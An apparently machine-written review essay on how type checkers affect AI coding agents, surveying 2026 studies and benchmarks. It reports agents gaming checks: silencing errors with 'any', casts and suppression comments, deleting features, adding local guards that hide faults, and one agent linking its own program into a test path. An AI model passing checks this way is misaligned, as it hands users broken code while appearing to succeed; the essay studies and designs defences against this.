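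One way to avoid distractions is to show the agent only new errors. Into, who also works on Pyrefly, recommends a command that suppresses all existing errors in a project before the agent starts. Any error that appears afterwards is likely to come from the agent's changes. This should keep the agent from leaving its task to repair old imports, though it wouldn't make the checker more informative about unannotated code.

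*Into* compares three ways of connecting a checker to an agent. The simplest is a text file that explains when and how to run the checker, but agents don't follow such files consistently. A hook runs the checker automatically at a fixed moment, such as when the agent is about to stop. The agent can also communicate with the checker through the Language Server Protocol, the interface that code editors use, but this uses more tokens and makes it harder to keep the reports up to date with the edits.

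A hook that runs only when the agent stops is similar to the single final check that failed in the Pyrefly experiment. It might still work if the agent can't finish until it has dealt with the errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

Some agent software now has automatic checks built in. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes an open-source system that uses the Language Server Protocol. After each relevant change, it keeps the error reports short by ranking the errors, removing duplicates and capping the number per file and in total. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system resolved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier systems using the same model. It differs from those systems in many other ways, including how it manages the model's memory and decides when to stop, and the developers didn't test the effect of the error reports separately.

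More feedback does not always produce better code. *LintEval* (2026) measures how well models clean up files in response to a linter's warnings. Three models removed more of the warnings over three rounds of feedback, but the share of files that passed their tests fell slightly.

### How much detail an error message should contain

Compiler developers usually keep error messages short because people tend to skim long ones. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, tested whether language models benefit from more detail. They wrote ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines, such as a search tree and a route finder, and made six faulty versions of each by planting one type error. In the search tree, for example, one fault removes a call that measures the height of a branch:

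```
avl_height(avl_left(t)) - avl_height(avl_right(t))   # correct
avl_left(t) - avl_height(avl_right(t))               # a tree minus a number
```

The programs are in Shplait, a teaching language that infers nearly all types without annotations. Its type checker collects every constraint the code places on a type and looks for a solution that satisfies them all. When there is no solution, the checker reports where it found the conflict, which may be far from the mistake. The reported line contained the planted error in 39 of the 60 faulty programs. In the others, the error was up to 44 lines away.

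The agent was Aider, running a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. It attempted each faulty program at four levels of detail, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, for a total of 2,400 trials. They later ran it with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and once more after replacing all the names in the programs with meaningless letters.

| Feedback on the error | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku, names replaced |
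|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only, no type checker | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| The types and the reported location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| The types and all expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

For Qwen2.5, each additional level of detail raised the fix rate by five to eight percentage points. Haiku gained little on the original programs because it fixed nearly all of them anyway. When the names were meaningless, it again did best with the most detailed messages, but the bare types were less useful to it than the failed tests. (A bug in the experiment added a location to some of the messages that should have contained only the types, so the difference between the second and third levels may be too small.)

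Results varied widely between programs, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5 never fixed the missing height call in ten runs with test results alone. It succeeded nine times when the message gave only the two conflicting types, but only once when the message included the location and twice when it included all the expressions. Extra detail can direct a model to the wrong part of the code.

The comparison with the untyped condition is also less clear than the comparison between the typed levels, because without the checker the agent received a list of failed tests instead of a type error. This changed both the kind and the amount of information it had. Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that a type error points towards a cause, whereas a failed test only shows a symptom.

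Successful trials usually needed just one edit, so the better messages helped mainly by leading the model to a good first edit, not by guiding it through many attempts. Checking helped differently in the Pyrefly experiment, where the agent worked on longer tasks and regular checks kept it on course.

### Why fixed types nearly always meant passing tests

Programmers who like static types often claim that a program probably works if it passes the type checker. Krishnamurthi and Flatt found strong support for this in the Qwen2.5 trials with a type checker, where 854 of the 872 final programs without a type error (97.9%) passed all their tests.

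The researchers acknowledge that the design of their experiment favours this result. Each program was correct until they planted one error that the type checker could detect, and they told the agent to change as little as possible. Undoing the planted change therefore removed the type error and restored the correct program in one step. An agent fixing a real issue has no correct version to go back to. Its patch adds new behaviour, which can be wrong and still be well typed.

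The algorithms were also familiar. Haiku often identified them even without meaningful names, mentioning Dijkstra's route-finding method or AVL trees. A model can fill in a missing call in a well-known algorithm from memory, which would be harder in a company's private billing code. Shplait was also convenient because it has no equivalent of Python's `Any`, which the agent could have used to suppress the error without fixing it.

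Once a program passed the type check, the agent also received the test results and could try again. The 97.9% figure covers only final versions, so it excludes any well-typed but wrong attempts that the agent corrected after seeing a failed test.

One strength of the study is that every planted error had to make at least five tests fail. In an earlier version of the experiment, some errors were in code that the tests never reached, so the agent could "fix" them with meaningless edits.

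However, the count of 872 well-typed programs may be too low. Eighteen of them failed their tests, and exactly 18 trials ran out of time with failing tests. Another 780 trials with a type checker ended when Aider used up its three retries, and the published outcomes don't show whether the last version in each was well typed. If a tenth of those versions were well typed but failed their tests, about 90% of well-typed programs would have passed instead of 97.9%.

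## 2026: patches that satisfy the checker without being right

An agent can stop a checker from reporting an error by repairing the fault or by hiding it. Krishnamurthi and Flatt's 97.9% pass rate for well-typed programs comes from a language without `Any`, but TypeScript and Python offer several ways to silence an error. Researchers have begun to count how often agents use them, and some repair systems now check for the problems they cause.

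### One error, silenced and repaired

This TypeScript function stores a quantity that a customer typed into a form. If the form has no such field, `text` is `null`.

```typescript
function setQuantity(order: { quantity: number }, text: string | null) {
  order.quantity = text;     // error: string | null is not a number
}
```

Any of these replacements for the faulty line makes the error disappear:

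```typescript
order.quantity = text as any;                // the type any

order.quantity = text as unknown as number;  // a forced cast

// @ts-ignore
order.quantity = text;                       // a suppression comment

order.quantity = Number(text) || 0;          // a default value
```

A real repair converts the text and deals with entries that aren't valid quantities:

```typescript
const quantity = Number(text);               // null and "" become 0
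if (!Number.isInteger(quantity) || quantity < 1) {
  throw new Error("Invalid quantity: " + text);
}
order.quantity = quantity;
```

The compiler removes all types when it turns TypeScript into JavaScript, so `any`, the cast and the comment have no effect on the running program. The program still stores text, so adding 1 to an order of 3 gives `"31"`.

| Stored quantity when the customer enters | 3 | three | nothing (`null`) |
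|---|---|---|---|
| `any`, cast or comment | the text `"3"` | the text `"three"` | `null` |
| Default value | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | 3 | none, reports an error | none, reports an error |

The default value is the hardest of these to notice. It contains no escape hatch, its type is correct, and it works for every valid entry. But an order for "three" goes through with a quantity of 0, and nobody learns that the program couldn't read it. The same line might be right in another program, such as a survey that counts a blank answer as zero, so the type checker can't determine whether it is correct.

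OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt for coding agents that covers all of these problems except suppression comments. The prompt tells the model to avoid unnecessary casts such as `as any` and rules out silent defaults, broad error handlers and "success-shaped fallbacks". OpenAI gives no figures on how often the model does these things with or without the prompt.

### "any" in agents' pull requests

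Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared how agents and people use TypeScript's types. They searched a public collection of pull requests for type-related changes, first with text patterns and then with GPT-4o, which left 545 pull requests from five agents and 269 from people. On average, an agent's pull request added `any` 2.16 times and a person's 0.24 times. The agents also used more casts and more non-null assertions, which tell the compiler to assume that a value isn't null.

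The main weakness of the comparison is that agents and people may have worked on different tasks, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Converting a JavaScript file to TypeScript can require dozens of new types, while correcting one declaration takes a single edit. The averages are also per pull request, not per line of code, so the agents' pull requests may just have contained more typed code. Agents used more of every type construct in the study, including the safe ones, and averaged 5.5 to 6.7 different advanced features per pull request, compared with 2.7 for people.

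The number of `any` uses also varied widely between pull requests. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about six uses, so a few pull requests with very many uses probably account for much of the agents' average. Among the agents, Cursor added about 2.5 uses of `any` for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

A new `any` doesn't always silence an error, and the researchers didn't check how many did. A comparison on identical tasks would be more informative, like the SALT experiment's count of `Any` but with human participants.

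Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, and Lee and colleagues suggest that projects may be taking on type problems without noticing. But these rates don't show that reviewers are more lenient with agents, because many of the human pull requests had no decision. Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones, so 72% of the human ones were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open. Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones.

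### AgenticTyper: comparing the compiled code

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to suppress an error. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) adds types to old JavaScript programs, many of which have no tests. The TypeScript compiler can check ordinary JavaScript when comments declare the types, so the system's agents, which run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, try to resolve each error by adding or correcting these comments.

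After every edit, AgenticTyper compiles the file and compares the result with the compiled original. Compilation removes types, so any difference means the agent has changed what the program does. AgenticTyper alerts the agent when it finds a difference.

Some errors can't be resolved under this rule. For example, an old program may rely on JavaScript's automatic conversion of text to numbers, which TypeScript reports as an error. The agent suppresses such errors with the comment `@ts-expect-error`. Unlike `@ts-ignore`, this comment causes an error if the line below it has none, so TypeScript flags suppressions that are no longer needed. If the agent thinks the original error is a real bug, it marks the comment for human review. If the code is valid but TypeScript can't express it, the agent adds a neutral explanation.

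Pohle tested the system on two company programs, with three runs each:

| | Larger program | Smaller program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 75,000 | 6,000 | 81,000 |
| Type errors at the start | 570 | 63 | 633 |
| Necessary suppressions | 327 | 56 | 383 |
| Additional suppressions | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The additional suppressions were avoidable. In some cases, the agent suppressed an error everywhere a value was used instead of once where the value came from.

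The paper's abstract describes all 633 errors as resolved, but the agents silenced about 65% of them with 409 suppression comments, assuming one error per comment. The work is still useful because it took 20 minutes and cost $25, compared with a working day for an experienced developer, and the team can now see any new error that appears. The paper doesn't report how many of the 383 necessary suppressions mark real bugs, which would be the most useful number for a maintainer.

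Comparing compiled code can catch unintended changes to a program's behaviour, but it doesn't detect edits that merely silence the type checker. In the `setQuantity` example, the versions with `any`, the cast and the comment all compile to the same JavaScript as the faulty line, so they would pass. The comparison would flag the real repair because it changes the JavaScript. A repair layer could use this method for edits that only add types, but it would need another method for edits that are supposed to change the program.

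### CodeCureAgent: deciding whether a warning is real

CodeCureAgent, the 2025 system by Joos and colleagues, decides whether to repair or suppress a warning before it touches the code. It works on Java programs and on warnings from SonarQube, a tool that looks for bugs, security problems and poor style. One of these warnings concerned a method in simplified form like this:

```java
boolean newerIsGreater(Version a, Version b) {
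    return newerIsLower(b, a);     // warning: arguments in the wrong order
}
```

The swapped order is deliberate, because it reverses the comparison. An agent that "corrected" it would break the method.

CodeCureAgent handles each warning in stages:

1. An agent reads the documentation of the rule and searches the project for related code. It then answers whether the rule really applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program.
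2. If it judges the warning to be real, a second agent edits the code. If not, the second agent adds a suppression comment, preferably one that covers a single line.
3. The system builds the project, reruns SonarQube to confirm that the warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. If anything fails, the second agent receives the messages and tries again.

With GPT-4.1 mini, CodeCureAgent classified 304 of 1,000 warnings as false positives, and 968 of its changes passed all the checks. One researcher then inspected 291 cases by hand and found that CodeCureAgent had classified the warning correctly and made a correct change in 251 (86.3%).

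CodeCureAgent dismissed 100 of the warnings in the inspected sample as false, but 19 of them were real. The checks in the last stage can't catch this mistake, because a suppression comment removes the warning without affecting the build or the tests.

The checks do catch many bad edits. Joos and colleagues removed them one at a time and counted the changes that the full set would have rejected:

| Checks in use | Bad changes accepted, of 1,000 |
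|---|---|
| Build and SonarQube | 9 |
| Build only | 123 |
| None | 249 |

The tests added little here, possibly because most of the warnings were about style. Tests matter more when a repair changes how a program handles missing values, as in the NullRepair comparison.

CodeCureAgent can also edit the tests. In one project, it replaced a fixed line ending with one that adapts to the operating system. A test that simulated Windows then failed because it split the output at the old line ending, and the agent corrected the test. That was correct, but the same permission would let an agent rewrite a test that had found a real mistake.

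### Deleting the code that contains the error

An agent can also remove an error by deleting the code around it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, such as a database module that imported code from the web interface. Three Claude models reviewed each pull request five times without help and five times with reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Another set of runs used CodeAssure without its check for deleted files.

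| Runs in which the agent removed the new feature, of 125 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Checker, no deletion check | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Checker with deletion check | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Fable, the largest model, deleted code most often when it worked alone. It eliminated the violations in 80% of its unaided runs but properly repaired them in only 45%. With the full checker, its repairs compiled and kept the feature in 93% of runs.

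The agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, which may have made deletion more likely. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure. The checker detected every planted violation, which it might not do in ordinary projects, but the deletions in the unaided runs don't depend on how good the checker is.

Wynter also included five pull requests with nothing wrong in them. Agents without the checker usually edited the code anyway. Any repair layer that, like PAGENT, asks a model to rewrite every patch it receives may also make unnecessary changes to correct patches.

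### PatchBench: the same output on ordinary inputs

A patch can pass the project's tests and still change results that the tests don't cover. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with security patches. It tested 11 agents on 213 tasks from C and C++ projects. In each task, a certain input makes the program access memory it shouldn't, and the agent must fix the cause.

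To check the patches, the researchers generated many variations of the crashing input. Some also crashed the program and others were harmless. They ran these inputs on the agent's version and on a version with a reference patch that they had checked by hand. A patch counted as correct only if it met all of these conditions:

- None of the inputs caused a memory error.
- The project's tests passed.
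- On harmless inputs, the program produced the same output as the version with the reference patch.

On average, 83.1% of the agents' patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% met all the conditions. Omitting the comparison of outputs would have raised the average solved rate by 8.1 percentage points, and the rates for individual agents by 4.7 to 11.3 points. About 15% of the patches that passed every other check therefore changed what the program does with harmless inputs.

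In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without updating its counter, which led to a memory error. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. The error disappeared, but the library now returned a different number of faces. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, the agent Buttercup stopped a crash by deleting the whole block that read information about encrypted connections.

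A difference in output doesn't always mean that a patch is wrong, so the researchers reviewed all 18 patches by OpenAI's Codex agent that had failed only this comparison. They judged all of them incorrect.

These are memory errors, not type errors, but many of the bad patches resemble a badly placed check for `None`. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash and failed a later check, 41 added a local guard near the crash but left other ways to trigger the same fault. The benchmark makes this mistake more likely because Shen and colleagues chose only bugs whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so the 8.1 points may not apply to patches in general. Even among the Codex patches that passed the full set of checks, 7.1% left part of the cause unfixed.

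### Where the 22.7% figure comes from

Some of the problems that agents introduce stay in a project for months. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits in which an AI tool had left its name, from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis before and after each commit to find new issues, then looked for the same issues in the latest version of the code. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) cite this percentage for issues introduced by agents in *Who Finishes the Job?*.

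This figure has little to do with types. The researchers used two linters and a security scanner, but no type checker, and 89.3% of the issues they found were code smells, such as unused variables. The most common problem, with 41,374 cases, was an error handler that catches too much. Claude Code added this one to the web archiving tool ArchiveBox:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
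except:
    pass
```

If the file is missing or damaged, the program continues without reporting the problem, much as it does with the default of 0 in `setQuantity`. Developers fixed this handler within hours. In another project, firecrawl, an undefined variable that would crash the program remained in the code for 42 days.

The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how long people's mistakes survive by comparison. Issues introduced more than nine months earlier were no less likely to remain (22.8%) than those from the last three months (21.3%). When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the issues were real, and the program had correctly determined whether an issue survived in about 85% of cases. An issue also counts as gone if someone deletes or rewrites the file, and normally would if someone suppressed the warning, since linters stop reporting it. Some of the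 77.3% that disappeared may therefore have been suppressed rather than repaired.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged pull requests from agents and people. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' pull requests needed a follow-up fix, compared with 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had found agents' Python changes no more likely than human ones to introduce bugs, so the evidence on merged code is mixed. Neither study separates type errors from other faults.

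### Acceptance tests for a repair layer

Before a repair layer replaces an agent's patch, it should confirm that it hasn't added any escape hatches. A script can count the uses of `any`, casts and suppression comments before and after the repair, and check that the type checker's settings haven't changed. OpenAI's *Prompting* gives a similar example goal for an agent, converting a project to TypeScript so that it compiles in strict mode without explicit `any`. That goal alone would still allow a forced cast or a `@ts-ignore` comment. A complete ban on suppressions would be too strict for old code, as AgenticTyper's 383 necessary suppressions show, but the layer could send each new one to a person with an explanation.

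The layer should also leave the program's behaviour unchanged except where the issue requires a change. For edits that only add types, it can compare the compiled code. For other edits, it has to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. PatchBench had a reference patch for this comparison, but in ordinary use there isn't one. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing with the unpatched program instead, although this also flags the intended changes in a correct patch. A person or another model then has to read the issue and decide which differences it requires.

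Finally, the repaired patch should pass tests that the layer didn't write and can't edit or delete. If a test seems wrong, like the one with the Windows line endings, the layer can report it to the maintainers. If the project has no tests for the changed lines, a separate model could write some from the issue text without seeing the repair.

In the `setQuantity` example, counting escape hatches would catch `any`, the cast and the comment, but miss the default of 0. That default would also pass every test that enters a valid number. Only a test that enters invalid input such as "three" and expects an error would catch it, and whoever writes that test has to know that the shop should refuse the order.

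## 2026: whether type errors still hold coding agents back

Repairing type errors is worthwhile only if they still hold agents back. Measurements from 2026 suggest that current agents lose little time to them, and that a type checker often doesn't help an agent solve more benchmark tasks. But these measurements mostly leave out the errors that an agent never notices, which are the ones a repair layer is supposed to catch.

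### GitHub's case for types

In GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (December 2025), Cassidy Williams presents the common view that subtle errors slip through more easily when programmers haven't written every line themselves, and that AI tools are producing more and more such code. A type checker can compare what each piece of code expects with what it receives, whoever or whatever wrote it. Williams calls types a shared contract between developers, frameworks and AI tools, and says they catch the kind of surprise generated code can introduce, such as a function that unexpectedly returns text.

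This argument about the reliability of the finished code is plausible, but Williams's evidence for it is weaker. She asks readers to imagine that 94% of their failures went away, but that figure, from Mündler and colleagues, covers only compile errors. She also points to the growth of TypeScript, which became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025 after its number of contributors rose by 66% in a year. Popularity doesn't show that agents work better in a language, and GitHub attributes part of the growth to frameworks that set up new projects in TypeScript by default. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also develops TypeScript.

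### A small Git clone in 15 setups

In March 2026, Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, compared the speed and cost of an agent's work across languages. Yusuke Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, had Claude Code write a simplified version of the version-control program Git, using the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent wrote four commands from scratch and then added four more. Endoh repeated both phases 20 times in each of 15 setups, for a total of 600 runs. The setups were 13 languages, Python with strict mypy checks, and Ruby with a type checker called Steep. These are the averages for 11 of them:

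| Setup | Typing | Time, both phases | Cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | dynamic | 73 s | $0.36 | 219 |
| Python | dynamic | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| JavaScript | dynamic | 81 s | $0.39 | 248 |
| Go | static | 102 s | $0.50 | 324 |
| Java | static | 115 s | $0.50 | 303 |
| Python with mypy | checked | 125 s | $0.57 | 326 |
| Perl | dynamic | 130 s | $0.55 | 315 |
| TypeScript | static | 133 s | $0.62 | 310 |
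| Lua | dynamic | 144 s | $0.58 | 398 |
| Haskell | static | 174 s | $0.74 | 224 |
| Ruby with Steep | checked | 187 s | $0.84 | 304 |

Endoh reports that static typing increased both time and cost by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, apparently relative to plain Ruby. The 2.6 appears to come from Ruby with Steep. Haskell, the slowest of the static languages, took 2.4 times as long as Ruby.

Typing doesn't explain the ranking very well. Perl, Lua and Scheme are dynamically typed, yet all three took longer than Go, Rust and Java. Endoh lists other possible causes, including the large amount of Python, Ruby and JavaScript in the models' training data. Some languages also need configuration files before a project can start, which adds work in the first phase. In the second phase, OCaml, which is statically typed, took 47 seconds and JavaScript took 45.

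Comparisons of the same language with and without a checker are more relevant to type repair. Adding mypy to Python multiplied the agent's time by 1.7 and its cost by 1.5, and adding Steep to Ruby multiplied them by 2.6 and 2.3. However, the agent also had to write all the annotations, and the Python programs grew by 39%. Checking adds less overhead when the agent doesn't have to write annotations. In the experiment by Krishnamurthi and Flatt, whose language infers nearly all types, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 8,700 input tokens per trial with a type checker and 14,700 without one, because the lists of failed tests were longer than the type errors. It still finished sooner without the checker, in 58 seconds instead of 73.

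Endoh's experiment could hardly have shown that types prevent failures, because 597 of the 600 runs passed the tests. Two of the three failures were in Rust, and they came from a faulty test that looked for the agent's program in the wrong directory. The agent in the first Go run got around the fault by placing a link to its own program there, so from then on the test ran that Go program whatever language was being tested. In one of the Rust logs, the agent had complained, apparently correctly, that the tests were wrong, but Endoh took this for a hallucination.

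### Larger programs and less familiar languages

Endoh agreed that the task was small and that static types might help more in larger programs. GPT-5.6 Sol has since written two larger programs in many languages, with mixed results.

One program was a complete decoder for the compression format zstd, which the agents wrote from the official specification without seeing the tests. At a medium effort setting, they tended to write better programs at a lower cost in dynamic languages. At the highest setting, the order was mixed, and a couple of static languages did best. The other program was a version of the document converter Pandoc. The agents could use one set of tests, and a second, hidden set determined their scores. Typing had no strong relation to score or cost on this task. Popular languages did somewhat better than obscure ones on both programs, which fits Endoh's point about training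 data. Two tasks are too few to rank languages, but they cast doubt on a general rule that dynamic languages are cheaper for agents.

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, separated the effect of the language from the difficulty of the problem. They gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, with the tests visible. Success rates were similar across languages, except that Google's Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. The number of tokens that the models wrote differed more. For the three open models, the table shows it as a multiple of the number for Python:

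| | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Rust | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| OCaml | 1.44 | 1.69 | 1.54 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used more tokens in OCaml than in Python. Java is the most useful comparison, because it is statically typed but about as common as Python in public collections of code. The increase for Java ranged from nothing measurable to about a third. If the models' training data resemble the public collections, the models' unfamiliarity with OCaml probably explains much of its larger increase.

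Compile errors clearly held an agent back in one case, when Gemma 4 wrote OCaml. 92% of its failed versions didn't compile, so it seldom found out whether its algorithm worked. On one problem it was stuck on the same type errors for 14 consecutive attempts and several times repeated code it had already tried. It finally identified the error, and the program passed every test with its algorithm unchanged. A repair tool is best suited to this kind of problem, a local type fault in an otherwise correct program. But this case involved a small model and a language that is rare in training data.

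### The Evil Martians measurements

*Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (Nazarova, 2026), released in November by Evil Martians, a software firm that works with Ruby on Rails, is the most direct attempt to measure how much type errors slow agents down. It first compared agents' results on public benchmarks in ten languages. When tasks were equally difficult, agents solved about 65% of the issues in both typed and dynamic languages, and 67% in Python. After the firm corrected the language labels in three benchmarks, agents did no better in TypeScript than in plain JavaScript on any of them.

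One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual, has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, according to SWE-bench. With fewer than five projects per language on average, one unusual project can noticeably change a language's solve rate. Python isn't among the nine, so its 67% solve rate must come from other tasks. Adjusting for difficulty helps with both problems, but it can't make a Java project and a Ruby project equivalent. The comparison would probably have shown a very large advantage for typed languages, but it could easily have missed an advantage of a few points.

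The firm also ran agents 24 times on Rails and Rust projects and found that type errors took up less than 1% of the agents' time. In one run, an agent spent 13 minutes on a single web browser check, which was longer than all the Ruby type errors in 12 Rails runs took combined. Those errors therefore took at most about a minute per run on average.

In a third experiment, agents did 104 runs on one Rails app, working in plain Ruby, with the type checker Sorbet, or with RBS, a format for describing Ruby types in separate files. Agents that had type tools and were told to use them solved 57% to 61% of the tasks, compared with 58% in plain Ruby. The type tools took 20% to 28% of the agents' time.

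This experiment shows a clear drawback, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. If each of the three setups had about 35 runs and each run either succeeded or failed, the margin of error for the difference between two setups is about 23 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain like the 4.3 points that Pyrefly's developers measured on well-typed code at Meta. Reliably detecting a gain of that size would take roughly 2,000 runs per setup, or fewer if every setup used the same tasks and the results were compared task by task.

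The firm has a stake in the result because Ruby is a dynamic language. Ruby on Rails (2026) also credits the firm with building the framework's own benchmark of coding agents. But the firm has published all its runs and scripts, so others can check the figures.

### Agents seldom run the checker

Agents rarely use type checkers, so they get little help from them. Nazarova found that agents ran the TypeScript compiler in only one of ten TypeScript runs. When the firm installed a Claude Code plugin that provides type information, the agents edited files without using it.

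Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* shows the same habit in a much larger dataset of about 1.5 million conversations between Amazon employees and Kiro, the company's coding tool, from January to June 2026. Agents chose to run the available static checks in 3% to 22% of conversations, depending on the Claude model. The average number of errors per checked file fell from 3.0 with Sonnet 4 to 1.3 with Sonnet 4.6, and was 1.2 with Opus 4.8.

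So static errors remain fairly common in the files that agents check, even with recent models. They can still take up less than 1% of agents' time, because an agent can fix many of them in seconds. The largest group of errors in Kiro's data was imports that the checker couldn't find, rather than wrong types. These imports made up between 30% and 58% of the errors, depending on the model.

Kiro's data also show why error counts are hard to compare across languages. With Opus 4.6, the checks found at least one error in 26.7% of Java files, 8.6% of TypeScript files and 1.6% of JavaScript files. Kiro attributes the low JavaScript figure to weak analysis, not better code.

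Test files contained several times as many errors as ordinary source files, averaging 6.0 per file compared with 0.8 for Opus 4.8. This could mislead repair systems such as PySTAAR that rely on model-written tests, because a type error in a test can look like a fault in the program.

### Time lost and faults left behind

Measuring the time an agent spends on type errors can make a run that misses an error look better than one that fixes it, because the agent spends time only on errors it notices. In the `"33"` example, plain Ruby, like Python, raises no type error, so an agent that forgets to convert the order quantity loses no time, and the customer receives the wrong order. With a type checker, the same agent might spend a minute fixing the mistake.

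Low times can mean that agents make few type errors, that they fix them quickly, or that they don't notice them. The Evil Martians figures don't distinguish between these possibilities or include the number of faults left in the finished code.

Benchmark scores only partly fill this gap, because a project's tests may not cover a missing field, a number entered as text or an empty list. The median reference patch in SWE-bench Multilingual changes only ten lines, which leaves few places where an agent has to decide how to handle such inputs. The typed and the untyped solution can both pass even if only one handles bad data correctly.

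In the zstd experiment, the agents didn't see the tests. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 decoders in Clojure, a dynamic language that runs on the Java platform, failed tests because they converted bytes wrongly. Compressed data contain byte values from 0 to 255, but Clojure's `byte` function accepts only −128 to 127 and raises an error for anything larger. At the highest effort setting, 5 of 40 decoders had this fault. If the agents had seen the tests, they would probably have found and fixed it, and the results would have shown only a small loss of time.

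An ordinary type checker wouldn't have helped here either, because 200 has the right type for the conversion and only its size is wrong. To detect the fault, an analysis has to track each number's range as well as its type. This weakens GitHub's argument a little, since some surprises in generated code involve values that types don't describe.

Endoh has a broader objection to worrying about hidden type errors. Untested parts of a dynamically typed program may well contain some, but they are among the easiest bugs to detect and fix. Endoh thinks an agent that often made type errors would probably make logic errors about as often, and a type checker wouldn't solve that problem. This is a reasonable guess, but Endoh didn't measure either rate. Even if the rates are similar, removing the type errors can be worthwhile if it takes little effort.

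Passing tests is also weak evidence that a maintainer would accept the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Current agents are much stronger, so the rate has probably changed. Solve rates are still a limited measure of how types affect agents' work, because code can pass tests without being usable, particularly if one benefit of types is making code easier to change later.

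### Which findings conflict

GitHub's argument and Endoh's measurements are compatible, because Williams is concerned with errors that reach users, whereas Endoh measured the time and money needed to pass a set of tests. A typed program can take more time and money to write and still fail less often afterwards. However, Endoh's results conflict with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol tests on whether dynamic languages are generally cheaper for agents, and the larger tests deserve more weight for substantial programs.

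Developers disagree about running a type checker inside the agent's loop. *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) reports that agents did worse with type checks. When they checked only after the code was running, they found errors late and sometimes went in circles trying to fix them. When they checked after every edit, the checker's reports used even more of the model's limited context. The Pyrefly team found the opposite on Meta's well-typed code, where checks after each edit worked best and reduced the number of steps.

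The difference may come partly from the models, since Ronacher wrote in August 2025, and partly from the types. His agents had trouble with the elaborate types in some TypeScript libraries but worked well with Go's simpler ones. He gave no success rates, so the Pyrefly result is stronger evidence about well-typed Python. For a codebase with many complicated generic types, Ronacher's experience may still be more relevant.

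The Evil Martians and Pyrefly results differ but may not contradict each other. Evil Martians' Rails experiment was probably too small to detect a gain the size of Pyrefly's, and the two teams used different languages, tools and tasks. Pyrefly's own test on SWE-bench Verified, where few types are declared, also showed no meaningful change.

Kiro refers to other experiments in which agents couldn't finish until they had resolved the reported errors. This requirement reduced the acceptance of incorrect code from about 90% to about 8%, a far larger effect than any of the gains in solved tasks. But if "incorrect" means code with errors that the checker can report, the drop is almost automatic and doesn't show that the accepted programs worked as intended.

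Comparisons between languages don't show whether a repair layer is worthwhile, because a team that adds one keeps its language, its libraries and its model's familiarity with both, and doesn't have to annotate the whole program. The net gain depends on how many faulty patches the layer repairs and how many correct ones it breaks, and a language's average solve rate doesn't measure either. If type errors really take less than 1% of an agent's time, the layer can't save much time, so its benefit would have to come from faults that both the agent and the tests missed.

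The published Evil Martians runs could provide a first estimate of how common those faults are. Someone could send requests with missing, empty and malformed fields to the finished Rails apps from all 104 runs and count how many apps crash or store wrong data. If the versions with Sorbet or RBS did better, the type tools would have had a benefit that the solve rates didn't show. Repeating the test after running a repair layer on the plain Ruby versions would then show how much of that benefit the layer could provide without the 20% to 28% of extra time.
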